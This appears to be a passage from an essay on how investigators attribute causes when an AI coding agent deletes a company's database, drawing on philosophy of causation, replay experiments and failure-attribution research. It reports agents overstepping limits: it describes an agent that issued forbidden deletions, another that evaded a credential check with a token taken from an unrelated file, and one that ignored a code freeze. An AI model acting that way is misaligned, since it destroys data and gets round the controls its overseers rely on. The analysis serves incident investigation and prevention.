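Holding things at their actual values also solves a problem with the trigger. Suppose a clean-up job was due to delete the database at 14:06 if it was still there. Then T fails the but-for test, since without the agent's command the company would have lost the database a minute later. Halpern's own example has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle, with Suzy's rock arriving first. The remedy is to add variables for what each rock actually did. For the database, the investigators add "the clean-up job deletes the database", which was false that day because the agent got there first. Holding it at false and removing the agent's command leaves the database intact, so T is a cause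 and the clean-up job is not. (The company should still fix the clean-up job.)

The drawback of this flexibility is that the answer depends on which variables the investigators include. If they add separate variables for "only the alert was missing", "only the responder was missing" and "both were missing", they can hold the first two at false. Switching on the alert alone then prevents the failure, so the missing alert becomes a full cause instead of part of one. Halpern regards this as a merit, since someone who adds those variables presumably cares how the failure came about as well as whether it did. But two competent teams can then apply the same definition to the same facts and disagree. Halpern also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of cause is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. The investigators should therefore print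 their formula next to the column.

### Safeguards that only sometimes work

Real safeguards are less reliable than the formula assumes, so investigators have to estimate the probability that the company would have kept its database. They can do this using the three parts of the monitoring claim. Suppose the alert detects 70% of deletions like this one, responders at this company act on 90% of the alerts they get, and 80% of those who act do so within seven minutes. The chance that the alert and responder together would have saved the database is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 50%, well below the 70% that the seller of the monitoring software might quote.

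Investigators have to state the threshold they use to decide whether 50% counts as making a difference. Civil courts commonly ask whether something was more likely than not, and Australia's transport investigators use "probably". Investigators should set the threshold before they do the multiplication, because a team that already knows the result can usually find a threshold to suit it. They should also report the estimate itself, because a bare "yes" at 51% and a bare "no" at 49% look like opposite findings even though the inputs are too rough to distinguish the two estimates.

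The 70% figure also needs checking, because it is an average over many deletions. A monitor might catch nearly every deletion issued as a single plain command but hardly any inside a longer script. The investigators need the detection rate for the kind of command this agent issued.

The gate has the same problem, because it blocks an action only if a person reads the request and refuses it. People who approve dozens of requests a day may approve this one as well. If the company has gates elsewhere, its approval logs will show how often reviewers refuse requests.

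Weak safeguards can also mask each other, much as the alert and the responder do. Suppose three checks were missing, and each would have had a 40% chance of stopping the deletion. A team that tests them one at a time, and counts a check only if it would more likely than not have prevented the failure, will rule out all three. But if the checks work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The team should therefore test missing safeguards together as well as individually, even where no strict AND connects them.

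### Running it again with the safeguard on

With software, the investigators can sometimes add the missing safeguard and see what happens, rather than just imagine it as they have so far. They do this by *replay*, which means re-running the AI system from a recorded point, in an isolated copy of the company's systems, with one thing changed.

How much a replay can show about a safeguard depends heavily on where it starts. In the invented case, the agent issued the deletion command in 4 of 50 reruns. Suppose the investigators do another 50 runs from the beginning with a gate installed, and no database is lost. This is weak evidence that the gate works, because in most of those runs the agent would never have tried to delete anything. Even if the gate did nothing, and the four deletions fell at random among the 100 runs, all four would fall in the half without the gate about 6% of the time.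 The investigators would learn more by counting how often the gate received a deletion command and what happened next. It would be better still to start the replay at 14:05 with the command already issued, since the question about G takes T as given.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers software for such experiments. The software holds an agent's actions fixed up to a chosen step, makes one change, and reruns the agent from that point many times. The change can be resampling the action from the same model, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history the agent sees, or swapping the model. Replacing a tool's result with "this command is waiting for approval" comes close to adding an approval gate, though none of the options adds a safeguard directly. The output is a spread of outcomes with a margin of error.

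The result has to be a spread because runs from the same starting point can differ. Shah points out that the outputs of hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding differences and the way providers process requests in batches. A model on the company's own machine did replay exactly when it served one request at a time with a fixed random seed, but a company that rents its model can't set up those conditions.

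Random variation can also lead investigators to blame the wrong step. If they redraw an early, harmless step, the agent makes every later decision afresh, including the one that caused the failure, so the harmless step appears to have an effect. Shah's rule is to look for the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome. Changing one step at a time also gives wrong results when steps act jointly, as with the alert and the responder, so the tool has a separate method that varies several steps together. Shah has checked these methods only on small artificial cases with known answers, and the work does not cover real tools with side effects.

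A replay is only informative if an unmodified copy behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, restored each one several times, and continued with a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they departed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

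An investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have seen perfect agreement and trusted them. Comparing final results would not have helped, because they were the same in every run. So the first replay of the database case should have no gate, and the investigators should check it step by step against the transcript and the platform's log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing replay method that reports the result of such a check. Their own experiment did not include a language model, and they say that nobody has yet measured whether such differences change what a model does next.

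Even a faithful copy leaves two problems that better engineering won't remove. The first is that the safeguard may change the agent's behaviour. When a gate holds its command, the agent may wait or try to free the space another way. The PocketOS agent, for example, responded to a credential that didn't match by finding another. If the coding agent in the invented case responded to a refusal by deleting the files one by one, with each deletion too small to trigger the gate, the company would still have lost its data even though the gate worked. The investigators therefore have to keep the replay running after the gate acts. The second problem is that an agent may behave differently in a copy that looks like a test, so they still can't be certain of the result.

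The other problem is hindsight. Someone who has read the transcript can write a monitoring rule that catches this exact command every time in the replay, but that is weak evidence that the monitor the company would have had at 14:05 would have caught it. To guard against this, the investigators can test the alert as it was sold before the incident, with its default settings, or ask someone who hasn't seen the transcript to configure it. They should also run it on a few weeks of ordinary logs. A rule that catches the deletion but goes off two hundred times a day meets the first part of the monitoring claim but not the second, because nobody would have been reading the alerts.

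### Automated failure attribution

Reading transcripts and running replays takes time, and since 2025 researchers have tried to get language models to diagnose failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formulates the problem for systems in which several agents take turns on a task. It uses a but-for test to define the *decisive error*. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step, the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to follow correctly. If there are several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

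The later steps are repaired along with step t, so masking mostly disappears. If an agent makes independent fatal mistakes at steps 3 and 8, correcting step 3 also corrects step 8, and the definition selects step 3. This gives a unique answer to score against, but it omits that step 8 also needs fixing.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When, and three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The labelling took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels before they discussed them. Models did much worse, with the best method for naming the agent right 53.5% of the time and the best for naming the step right only 14.2% of the time. On the shorter logs, a model that read the whole log at once was worse than random guessing at finding the step, and every method's accuracy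 at this fell to nearly zero on the longest logs.

Those figures are now out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used the results of which earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their source and forward to their effects. It reports 72.3% on Who&When for the agent and 52.7% for the exact step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal activity of a language model as it reads the run. It beat the strongest rival method tested by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points on the two halves of Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that simply asking a model still works poorly, with no steady improvement as models get larger.

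The highest scores come from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, whose makers injected a single error into each run and so know where it is. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs, and the responsible agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs on which they scored it. Most of the increase from 52.7% is due to the change of dataset. In their comparison, the same model, with a simple prompt to read the whole run, found the step in 17.9% of cases in the old dataset and 69.7% in the new one. Planted errors are apparently much easier to spot than the naturally occurring errors in real incidents.

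These methods define a cause by what would have happened after a correction, but DeFA and most of its rivals never run the corrected version. Instead, a model reads the log and judges what would have followed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a label assigned by reading can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. Their example involves missing checks: the paper that introduced MAST, a widely used list of failure types in multi-agent systems, reported that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs".

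A decisive error is by definition an action that an agent took at some step. Jin and colleagues say that they consider only model actions as candidates. In the database case, the missing gate was not an action, and no agent was supposed to add it at any step, so even a method with 100% accuracy could not identify it as the decisive error. The same is true of the alert, the rota and the credential.

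These methods may find a check that an agent performed badly, but they miss a check that nobody built. If the company had used a second agent to review commands, and that agent had approved the deletion without looking at it, the approval would be a step that someone could correct, and DeFA looks for necessary operations that a step left out. A team that relied on these methods would conclude that a company with a careless reviewer had a safeguard problem, but that a company with no reviewer had only a problem with its coding agent.

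Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, call the definition "quite limited" and want to include what goes wrong before and after a run, such as a faulty prompt. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) lists policy overrides that suppress needed checks among the root causes to look for, which covers a safeguard that somebody switched off. In the benchmark in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models propose the reason for each faulty step and the ideal action. If a model proposes "ask a person to confirm" as the ideal action at 14:05, this hints that a gate was missing, but the investigators still have to turn the hint into an entry and test it.

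The but-for test can apply to more than actions. It can consider corrections to the agent's permissions, the approval settings and the rota as well as to the agent's steps, as the formula for the database does. Until a tool supports this, automated attribution can help investigators find the step behind T in a long transcript, but they will have to test the other four rows themselves.

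## Deciding which absent safeguards belong in the findings

The investigators now know that the missing gate made a difference, and that the missing alert and responder together did too. But many absences they never thought to list pass the but-for test as easily as the missing gate does. The company would still have its database if a second AI model had checked every command before it ran, if the hosting platform had delayed deletions by a week, or if a power cut had taken the agent offline at 14:04.

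The "many absences problem" is to work out which absence, out of an indefinitely large number, explains an outcome. Philosophers usually illustrate it with a gardener who fails to water the plants, which then die. The plants would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, yet nobody attributes their death to her. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* uses the example of milk that goes off because Clover did not put it in the fridge.

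The investigators need a reason to count the missing gate as a cause but not the absence of a power cut, since either would have prevented the failure. Otherwise a reader may fairly suspect that the investigators listed the safeguards they already wanted.

### Whether absences are causes

Beebee (2004) denies in *Causing and Nothingness* that absences cause anything. She takes causation to be a relation between events, and an absence is not an event, so neither a gardener's failure to water the plants nor the Queen's caused their death.

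Beebee still thinks absences can explain things. Following Lewis, she holds that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, which can include what the history lacked and how it would otherwise have gone. So it is true that the plants died because the gardener didn't water them. It is also true that they died because the Queen didn't water them, but hardly anyone who asks about the plants would find that an adequate answer. Beebee's own example is that she attended a seminar because no hungry polar bear attacked her.

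Phil Dowe thinks that causation requires a physical process, such as a transfer of energy, which an absence can't supply. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also describes a substitute relation, "causation*", that can involve absences. The investigators could use this term to describe the missing gate's role more carefully, but it wouldn't shorten their list because, as Beebee points out, Dowe's definition, like Lewis's, includes far too many absences.

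Schaffer (2000) disagrees with both of them, arguing in *Causation by Disconnection* that some causes have no physical connection with their effects. His best-known example is a gun, which Vaassen (2022) explains in detail in *Absence and Abnormality*. In a cocked revolver, a spring pushes on the hammer, and a small catch, the sear, holds it back. Pulling the trigger only moves the sear out of the way. The causal chain from the finger to the bullet therefore includes the absence of the sear, so anyone who denies that absences are causes has trouble explaining how pulling a trigger causes a shot.

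Some philosophers accept that result. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Aronson's 1971 example of a catch that holds a stretched spring. Releasing the catch transfers nothing to the weight on the spring, so Aronson called the release an enabling condition and not a cause. An investigator could hardly adopt this view, because she would have to classify pulling a trigger as a background condition.

The dispute also affects the law. In *Disconnection and Responsibility* (2012), Schaffer argues that the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who denies that absences are causes, has to give a disjunctive account of responsibility to handle cases such as negligence. In *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (2025), Stark discusses Andrew Simester's opposing view that an omission can cause an outcome, and asks for a fuller explanation of why the law should adopt this view when it could make omissions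 a separate ground of responsibility.

Investigators can leave open whether absences are causes. Beebee and her opponents agree that the outcome depended on the absence, and she argues that both sides should prefer "because" to "caused" for absences. Everyone here could accept the sentence "The company lost the database because no gate held the command." But none of them has so far supplied a way to leave out the absence of a power cut. There are too many such absences, whether they count as causes or only as explanations.

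Botterill and Lavelle (2013), in *The Absent Relata Problem*, find the accounts of Beebee, Dowe and Schaffer unsatisfactory and start from contrastive explanation instead. Contrasts help because investigators who compare the company with another that stopped a similar deletion only have to list the safeguards the other company had. But they have to choose the other company, and they will presumably choose one that does things properly, so they are already relying on a norm.

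### What sets the gardener apart

The obvious answer is that watering the plants was the gardener's job. Beebee considers several versions of this answer. Hart and Honoré singled out abnormal omissions, but the legal scholar Jane Stapleton objected that some routine omissions count too. A man who ignores his dog's eye disease is a cause of its blindness, even if he has always neglected the dog, because we expect an owner to act for moral reasons. She adds that knowledge also matters. If nobody could have foreseen a drug's side effect, it would be silly to say that the manufacturer's failure to warn of it caused the injury.

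Beebee grants that people ordinarily call an absence a cause if the outcome depended on it and it was either abnormal or a breach of some norm. She rejects this rule as an account of causation because it implies that two people who disagree about what a manufacturer could foresee must also disagree about what caused the injury.

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, accepts that norms are part of causation by omission, and she defended the view again in a 2005 paper. In her example, Barry promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. McGrath proposes, roughly, that an omission causes an outcome if the omitted thing is a *normal would-be preventer* of it. Such a thing would have prevented the outcome, and it would have been a normal way for the outcome to be prevented, if anything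 had prevented it.

McGrath uses "normal" to mean what ought to happen by some standard that applies to the situation. Many kinds of standard count. People ought to keep promises, alarm clocks ought to ring at the set time, and habits can set standards too. One standard is enough, so a habitual liar who promises to water a plant and doesn't is still a cause of its death, even though nobody who knew him would have expected him to water it. Likewise, a company can't excuse the agent's credential by saying that everybody there ignores the access policy.

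McGrath reaches her proposal by ruling out others, including one that engineers may find attractive. It counts an omission as a cause if the omitted thing came close to happening. On this view, the deletion alert belongs in the findings because someone could have turned it on with one click, while a gate that would have taken three weeks to build perhaps does not. Beebee objects that any cut-off for "close enough" would be arbitrary. The view would also favour the worst companies, since a company that would never have considered adding a gate was far from having one.

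McGrath and Beebee disagree about what people mean when they say that Carlos did not cause the plant's death. McGrath thinks they are right. Beebee thinks they mistake an unhelpful explanation for a false one. McGrath replies that if Beebee's account makes Barry's and Carlos's omissions equally good explanations, people who confuse explanation with causation ought to blame both, and they don't. (Experiments do show that norms influence which absences people call causes, but both sides can accept that.)

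The investigators don't need to settle this, because their record has one column for whether a safeguard's absence made a difference and another for whether the safeguard was expected. On either view, they can leave the absence of a second AI model out of the findings and still recommend that the company get one, since its absence made a difference.

Vaassen's revolver example shows a problem with using norms to decide which absences are causes. Once someone has pulled the trigger, the sear is meant to be out of the way, so its absence violates no norm, yet that absence is part of how the gun fires. This refutes the simple rule that only abnormal absences are causes. McGrath's proposal works for a revolver cocked by hand, because the sear staying in place is what normally keeps such a gun from firing. But in a double-action revolver, pulling the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases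 it. The sear could then stop the shot only by malfunctioning, so it is not a normal preventer, and McGrath's proposal wrongly excludes its absence from the causes.

The same thing can happen in software. Suppose the monitoring software mutes all alerts during scheduled maintenance, as its makers intended, and the agent deletes the database during maintenance. No one broke a rule and nothing malfunctioned, but an account of the failure that left out the muted alert would be incomplete. A sensible policy is to require a norm only for safeguards that were absent all along. If an event in the run-up to the failure removed a safeguard, and the removal made a difference, the removal goes into the findings with the note "worked as designed".

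### An alert that somebody switched off

In a variant of the invented case, the company has the alert and someone is on call. At 13:30, an engineer who is tired of false alarms switches the alert off. At 14:05, the agent issues its command, and the deletion runs to completion. If the alert had been on, the responder would have cancelled the deletion.

Philosophers call this *double prevention*. The engineer prevented the alert, which would have prevented the loss. Ned Hall used such cases in "Two Concepts of Causation" (2004) to argue that the word "cause" covers two relations. One is *dependence*, in which the second event would not have happened without the first. The other is *production*, in which the first event helps to bring about the second through a connected series of steps.

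The agent's command produced the loss, and the loss depended on it. (If the clean-up job had been due at 14:06, the command would still have produced the loss, but the loss would no longer have depended on it.) The loss also depended on the engineer switching off the alert, but switching it off did not produce the loss. No series of steps leads from the engineer's click to the deletion, and the monitoring software might run on another continent. Mumford and Anjum (2009) point out in *Double Prevention and Powers* that calling this causation means accepting that causes and effects need no continuous chain of events between them, and that whether one thing caused another can depend on matters outside the two. Here it depends on the on-call rota, because switching off the alert would have made no difference if nobody had been on call.

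Switching the alert off is no different from never having turned it on, as far as dependence and production go. In both cases the loss depends on the lack of an alert, and that lack doesn't produce anything. Philippa Foot, whom McGrath discusses, would call both allowing, because a person can allow something either by not stopping a sequence already under way or by removing an obstacle, as when someone pulls out a plug and lets the water run. McGrath replies that removing an obstacle can go beyond allowing, since a man who blows up a dam does more than let the villagers below it drown.

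Switching off the alert is an event with a time and a person attached, so investigators can chart it and ask what prompted it. If the alert had never been on, the repair would be to turn it on, but here somebody also has to deal with the false alarms or the engineer will switch it off again.

People also have more reason to expect a safeguard that a team has been running than one it never had. McGrath describes a man who hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant. He has no duty to do so, but his habit sets a standard, and when he forgets and the plant dies, his omission counts as a cause. Similarly, a team that has run an alert for a year has given others a reason to rely on it. The awkward result is that a team that stops running an alert gets a finding against it, while a team that never ran one may get none unless the investigators also look for other sources of expectation.

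People who readily say that pulling a trigger causes a shot may still be reluctant to say that the engineer who switched off the alert caused the loss. In one of Hall's examples, a fighter plane malfunctions and can't intercept a bomber, which then destroys its target. Most people don't call the malfunction a cause of the explosion. A likely reason is that the fighter had not yet begun to hold the bomber back, whereas the sear in a cocked gun is already holding back the hammer. At 13:30 the alert wasn't holding anything back either. A gate that has stopped a delete command is, like the sear, already holding something back, and if an impatient engineer overrides it, the deletion starts at once. That engineer will probably get more of the blame than the one who muted the alert, but the loss depends on both acts in the same way, so both should have a row in the findings.

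### Sorting the safeguards by what happened to them

*Barrier analysis* is a common method in safety engineering. An analyst names the hazard, what it could harm and the barriers between them, then asks whether each barrier was present and worked and, if not, why.

Tripod Beta, which grew out of research that Shell funded in the 1980s and 1990s, uses a diagram in which an "agent of change" (any source of harm) acts on an "object" and results in an "event". For the database, the deletion command acts on the production database and results in its loss. The analyst then adds the barriers that could have prevented the event and classifies them. A *failed* barrier should have worked but didn't, such as a faulty seat belt or one the driver did not wear. A *missing* barrier is one that best practice called for but the organisation had not set up. An *inadequate* barrier worked as intended but was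 not enough to prevent the event. Replit's code freeze looks like an inadequate barrier if it was only an instruction that the agent could disobey.

"Failed" covers a lot in this scheme, so it helps to divide it further. The table does so for the deletion alert.

| State | What the investigators would find | What they would ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Never provided | The alert was never on | Did anyone consider it, and who decided? |
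| Failed | The alert was on but did not detect the deletion | Was it faulty, or could it never have detected this kind of command? |
| Switched off | Someone, or some other software, had disabled it | Why, and who was able to? |
| Bypassed | The alert was working, but the deletion took a route it did not cover | Who knew of that route? |
| Ignored | The alert went out and nobody acted on it | How many false alarms had there been that week? |

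A credential check initially stopped the PocketOS agent, but the agent bypassed it by using a token from an unrelated file. A finding of "no access control" would therefore be wrong, and it might lead the company to add a second check that duplicates the first.

In the original version of the invented case, all three missing safeguards are of the "never provided" kind. Investigators using Tripod Beta would then ask why. The immediate cause of the missing alert is that nobody turned it on when the company set up its monitoring. A precondition might be that the person who did the setup assumed the hosting platform sent its own alerts, and the underlying cause might be that the company had no checklist for new systems. Under Tripod Beta, investigators make recommendations only about barriers and underlying causes, on the theory that retraining one person won't stop the next person from making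 the same mistake.

Tripod Beta counts a barrier as missing only when best practice called for it, so where no best practice exists yet, no barrier can be missing. A team could apply the method correctly to a company that gave an AI agent full access with no checks, and still report no missing barriers. It is safer to record first whether the safeguard was present and then, separately, whether anyone had reason to expect it.

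### Naming the source of the expectation

For every absence that may go into the findings, the investigators write down where the expectation came from. There are four usual sources.

- *A written rule* may be a law, a contract, a company policy or a standard the company had adopted. The investigators quote the clause and check that it was in force on the day. A rule that everybody ignored still counts, but they should note that everybody ignored it, because writing the rule out again won't help.
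- *The design or the safety case* shows what the builders relied on. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If it says that a person will review destructive commands, then the lack of a review is a finding even if no policy mentions one.
- *Common practice* is what comparable organisations do. It needs better evidence than an investigator's impression, and it can mislead, since a whole industry may be careless in the same way. It is therefore better at showing that a safeguard was expected than at showing that it wasn't.
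- *A known earlier warning* can be a near miss, an audit remark, a complaint from an engineer or a published report of a similar failure elsewhere. The investigators have to show that it reached the company, or should have, before the failure.

These sources can conflict, as when a company's policy forbids broad credentials but every team hands them out. McGrath holds that one standard is enough, and that seems right for a record too, provided the investigators name the standard. Beebee's complaint that causes would then vary with people's norms matters less here, because a reader who rejects the standard can cross out the entry without changing the column on whether the factor made a difference.

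The entry should say what the company lacked, not who should have provided it. People do expect different things of different roles. In Beebee's football example, an attacker's failure to reach a cross counts as a cause of England's defeat and the goalkeeper's failure to reach it does not, although England would have won if the goalkeeper had got there and scored. But the investigators should look into whose role it was to build the gate only if someone has asked them to assign responsibility.

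### When there is no norm yet

AI agents are new enough that investigators will find no rule, safety case or settled practice for many safeguards. A norm written after an incident can't be the standard for that incident, though investigators may be tempted to write one. For example, guidance published in October can't be used to judge a deletion that happened in June.

A fair default is to record such a gap as a recommendation. A finding implies that the company fell short, while a recommendation means only that the safeguard would help next time. The gap should become a finding if investigators can show, from documents dated before the failure, that the safeguard was *feasible* and the danger was *foreseeable*. A safeguard was feasible if the company could have had it with the tools and staff available at the time. The danger also had to be foreseeable in Stapleton's drug example. The press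 reported in 2025 that Replit's agent had deleted a live database, so a company whose agent did the same a year later could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

If foreseeability were the only test, most of the absent safeguards would still qualify for the findings, because a company that foresees a deletion could guard against it in many ways. The evidence should therefore point to the particular safeguard, for example by showing that somebody had proposed it or that the company already used it against a similar danger.

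Suppose that in March the agent had deleted a test database, and the engineer who restored it had suggested an approval gate in her notes, but nobody acted on the suggestion. The company already had software that held new releases until a manager approved them, and could have extended it within a few days to cover delete commands. The missing gate is a finding, even though no rule required one, because the danger was known and the gate was feasible. A second AI model to check commands belongs in the recommendations instead, because nobody had proposed one and no product available at the time worked with the company's agent.

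With a few more facts about the company, the investigators can fill in the column:

| Factor | Expected to be otherwise? |
|---|---|
| T | Yes. Under the access policy, only administrators may delete live data (written rule) |
| K | Yes. The access policy limits every account to what its task needs (written rule) |
| G absent | Yes. An engineer proposed a gate in March, after the agent deleted a test database (earlier warning) |
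| M absent | Yes. The company's monitoring plan relied on the alert for all live systems (design) |
| R absent | Yes. Comparable companies with a live service have someone on call (common practice) |

A team that wants to protect its employer could abuse the default by claiming that no norm existed and moving every embarrassing gap from the findings to the recommendations. The investigators should therefore record where they looked for a norm. The team also can't use this excuse twice for the same gap, because once the company has received the recommendation, it counts as a prior warning if another agent deletes something.

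## Telling the trigger from the enabling conditions

The two columns filled in so far don't show which factor was the trigger. The command, the credential and the missing gate all made a difference, and all three departed from something people had reason to expect. The trigger has to be an event, but the database case contains several, including the engineer's instruction at 14:02, without which the agent would have deleted nothing. The investigators need a criterion for picking out the command as the trigger and treating the credential and the missing gate as background, though Mill thought there was no such criterion.

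Lawyers, philosophers and psychologists have since proposed several criteria for distinguishing causes from conditions. They usually write "cause" and "condition" where an investigator would write "trigger" and "enabling condition". The terms match only loosely, because by some of these criteria a standing state such as the missing gate counts as the cause.

### Abnormal events and voluntary acts

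Hart and Honoré gave the best-known legal answer in *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985). They start with the factors that pass the but-for test and ask which of them people ordinarily call causes. Lipton finds three requirements in their answer:

- The factor is either a voluntary human act or an abnormal condition, meaning one that is not part of the usual state or working of the thing in question.
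- If it is a condition, it is abnormal from the inquirer's point of view.
- No later act or abnormal event breaks the connection between the factor and the harm.

Hart and Honoré argue that people ask for causes when something has departed from its usual course, and that a factor present both in the disaster and in normal operation can't explain the departure. So when an arsonist burns down a house, lighting the fire is the cause and the oxygen is a condition.

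By this criterion the agent's command is the cause of the lost database. Although no human issued it, the command was abnormal, because the access policy reserved such deletions for administrators and the agent issued it in only 4 of 50 reruns. The credential and the missing gate are harder to classify, because the answer depends on what "normal" means. *Causes versus enabling conditions* (Cheng and Novick, 1991) distinguishes a statistical sense (what usually happens) from an ideal sense (what ought to happen). Both factors are conditions in the statistical sense, since the agent always had the credential and the company never had a gate. But the access policy forbade such a credential and an engineer had asked for a gate, so both are causes in the ideal sense.

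Neither the statistical nor the ideal sense of "normal" separates causes from enabling conditions well. Under the statistical sense, a company that goes without a gate for years makes its absence normal, so the missing gate counts as an enabling condition rather than a cause. The ideal sense makes the label depend on whether anyone minds the outcome. Cheng and Novick imagine daffodils and dandelions growing side by side, where the same sunlight would have to cause the weeds but merely enable the flowers. Likewise, the agent's broad credential would merely enable a useful repair in the morning but cause the loss in the afternoon.

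Lipton's objection from the famine applies here too, since a cause can be normal. He also shows that an event can meet the requirements without being a cause. A driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at an intersection. The speeding was abnormal, and it passes the but-for test because without it he would have reached the intersection at a different moment, but we wouldn't call it a cause of the collision. Similarly, suppose the coding agent had spent two minutes reading files it wasn't supposed to read, so that its command ran just after a colleague who would have noticed had left for lunch. Reading the files was abnormal, and the company would have kept its database otherwise, but it mattered only because it delayed the command.

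Lipton therefore replaces abnormality with two conditions. A cause must make the effect significantly more likely, and it must be a difference between what happened and a contrasting case in which the effect did not occur. The likelihood condition rules out the speeding and the snooping. But the command, the credential and the missing gate each made the loss more likely, so the contrast has to separate the trigger from the other two.

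### What the inquirer can control

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood tied causes to practical interests in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). In practical fields such as medicine and engineering, he argued, the cause of an event is the condition we can control to produce or prevent it. In his example, a car skids on a bend and overturns, and each person involved names the condition he could have changed. The driver says that he took the bend too fast, the county surveyor blames the road surface, and the manufacturer blames the car's design.

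Three people could disagree about the database in the same way. The engineer who gave the instruction could have worded it better or watched what the agent did with it, so she names the command. The operator who runs the company's systems issues the credentials, so he names the credential. A regulator can require approval gates across the industry, so it names the missing gate. They can all be right, and the company will be much safer if each of them fixes what they named.

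People can understand what caused a loss even when they couldn't have prevented it. A customer whose records vanished can understand that the agent's command destroyed them, though she had no control over the command, the credential or the gate, just as a peasant who can't make it rain can understand that a drought ruined the harvest. This is a problem for Collingwood's view that a cause is something the person asking can control, which implies that for the customer the loss had no cause. Collingwood accepted this consequence and held that a mere spectator finds no causes.

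People can also easily deny having control. A company that uses a rented model can say it has no power over what the model does, and a manager can say a gate was never in the budget. If investigators accept this, they will count as causes only the things the company was already willing to change. Control helps investigators decide who should receive each recommendation, but it is a poor way to identify the trigger.

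### What varies across the runs

Cheng and Novick define a cause by comparing cases. Someone who asks why a forest caught fire has a set of occasions in mind, roughly this day in the forest and other days there. They call this the *focal set*; "comparison set" is a plainer name. Within the set, they calculate a contrast for each factor:

contrast = (share of cases with the effect when the factor is present) − (share of cases with the effect when it is absent)

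Lightning is a cause of the forest fire because it has a clear positive contrast. Oxygen has no contrast because it is present on every occasion, so there is no probability of fire without oxygen to subtract. It is still an enabling condition because it makes a difference in another set of occasions, such as one that includes airless chambers. The stones on the forest floor are irrelevant because they make no difference in any set.

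In the database example, suppose the company has a second site with the same agent and the same kind of credential, but also an approval gate. The investigators rerun the task 50 times in a copy of each site.

| Site | Gate | Deletion command issued? | Runs | Databases lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| First | None | No | 46 | 0 |
| Second | In place | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Second | In place | No | 46 | 0 |

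The roles now depend on which runs they compare.

| Comparison set | Contrast for the command | Contrast for the missing gate |
|---|---|---|
| First site, all 50 runs | 4/4 − 0/46 = 1 | None: the gate is missing in every run |
| Both sites, all 100 runs | 4/8 − 0/92 = 0.5 | 4/50 − 0/50 = 0.08 |
| Both sites, only the 8 runs with the command | None: every run has the command | 4/4 − 0/4 = 1 |

At the first site alone, the command is the cause and the missing gate is an enabling condition. When the investigators add the second site, the missing gate has a contrast of 0.08. It is unclear whether that is enough to make it a cause, because Cheng and Novick require only a "noticeable" difference and leave the threshold to experiment. If the investigators then consider only runs in which the agent issued the command, the missing gate is the cause and the command is an enabling condition. The credential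 is an enabling condition in all three comparisons, provided that runs with a narrower credential would have ended differently.

Cheng and Novick also define a contrast for two factors acting together. Here, it is the difference the missing gate makes when the agent issues the command, minus the difference it makes when the agent does not. Across all 100 runs this is (4/4 − 0/4) − (0/46 − 0/46) = 1, compared with 0.5 for the command and 0.08 for the missing gate taken separately. So the best single description of what went wrong across the two sites is a deletion command with no gate to hold it.

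The same method applies to the engineer's instruction. All 100 runs began with it, but the command varied between runs, which is a reason to call the command the trigger even though the instruction came first. If two models run with the same misconfiguration and only one misbehaves, the model is the factor that varies.

Cheng and Novick tested the account in two experiments. In the first, 76 students read about Joan, whose garden thrives while some neighbours' plants shrivel. Either Joan's mother or an alien who knows almost nothing about plants asks her why. In their answers to the alien, 66% of students mentioned watering, compared with only 32% in answers to the mother. But the listener hardly affected what the students considered a cause. In both versions, 90% called watering a cause. Only about 20% said the same of sunlight, which fell equally on all the gardens, although every student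 knew that plants need it.

People leave out what they assume the listener knows, so an engineer interviewed after an incident may not mention the missing gate even if she considers it the cause.

The second experiment tested whether comparison or normality better explains what people call a cause. Seventy-eight students read one story about corn fields that differed only in soil richness and another about dandelions in a yard where only the sunlight differed. For the corn, about 90% called nutrients a cause of growth and 12% called sunlight a cause. For the dandelions, 7% called nutrients a cause and 93% called sunlight a cause. These percentages exclude students who had not understood the question as comparing the intended places. The pattern held whether the factor that varied was common or rare, and whether or not people wanted the plants.

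That is strong evidence that normality alone doesn't explain which factor people call the cause. But it doesn't quite fit the experiments Woodward cites, in which people favour the less normal of two factors. Perhaps normality matters mainly when both factors vary and people need another way to choose between them.

Neither experiment shows which comparison set an investigator should use. The students took theirs from the story, but a real incident doesn't come with one. The platform team can choose the first site and report that the gate was only a condition, while the team that maintains the agent can choose the 8 runs with the command and report the opposite, both with correct arithmetic.

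### What each factor leaves possible

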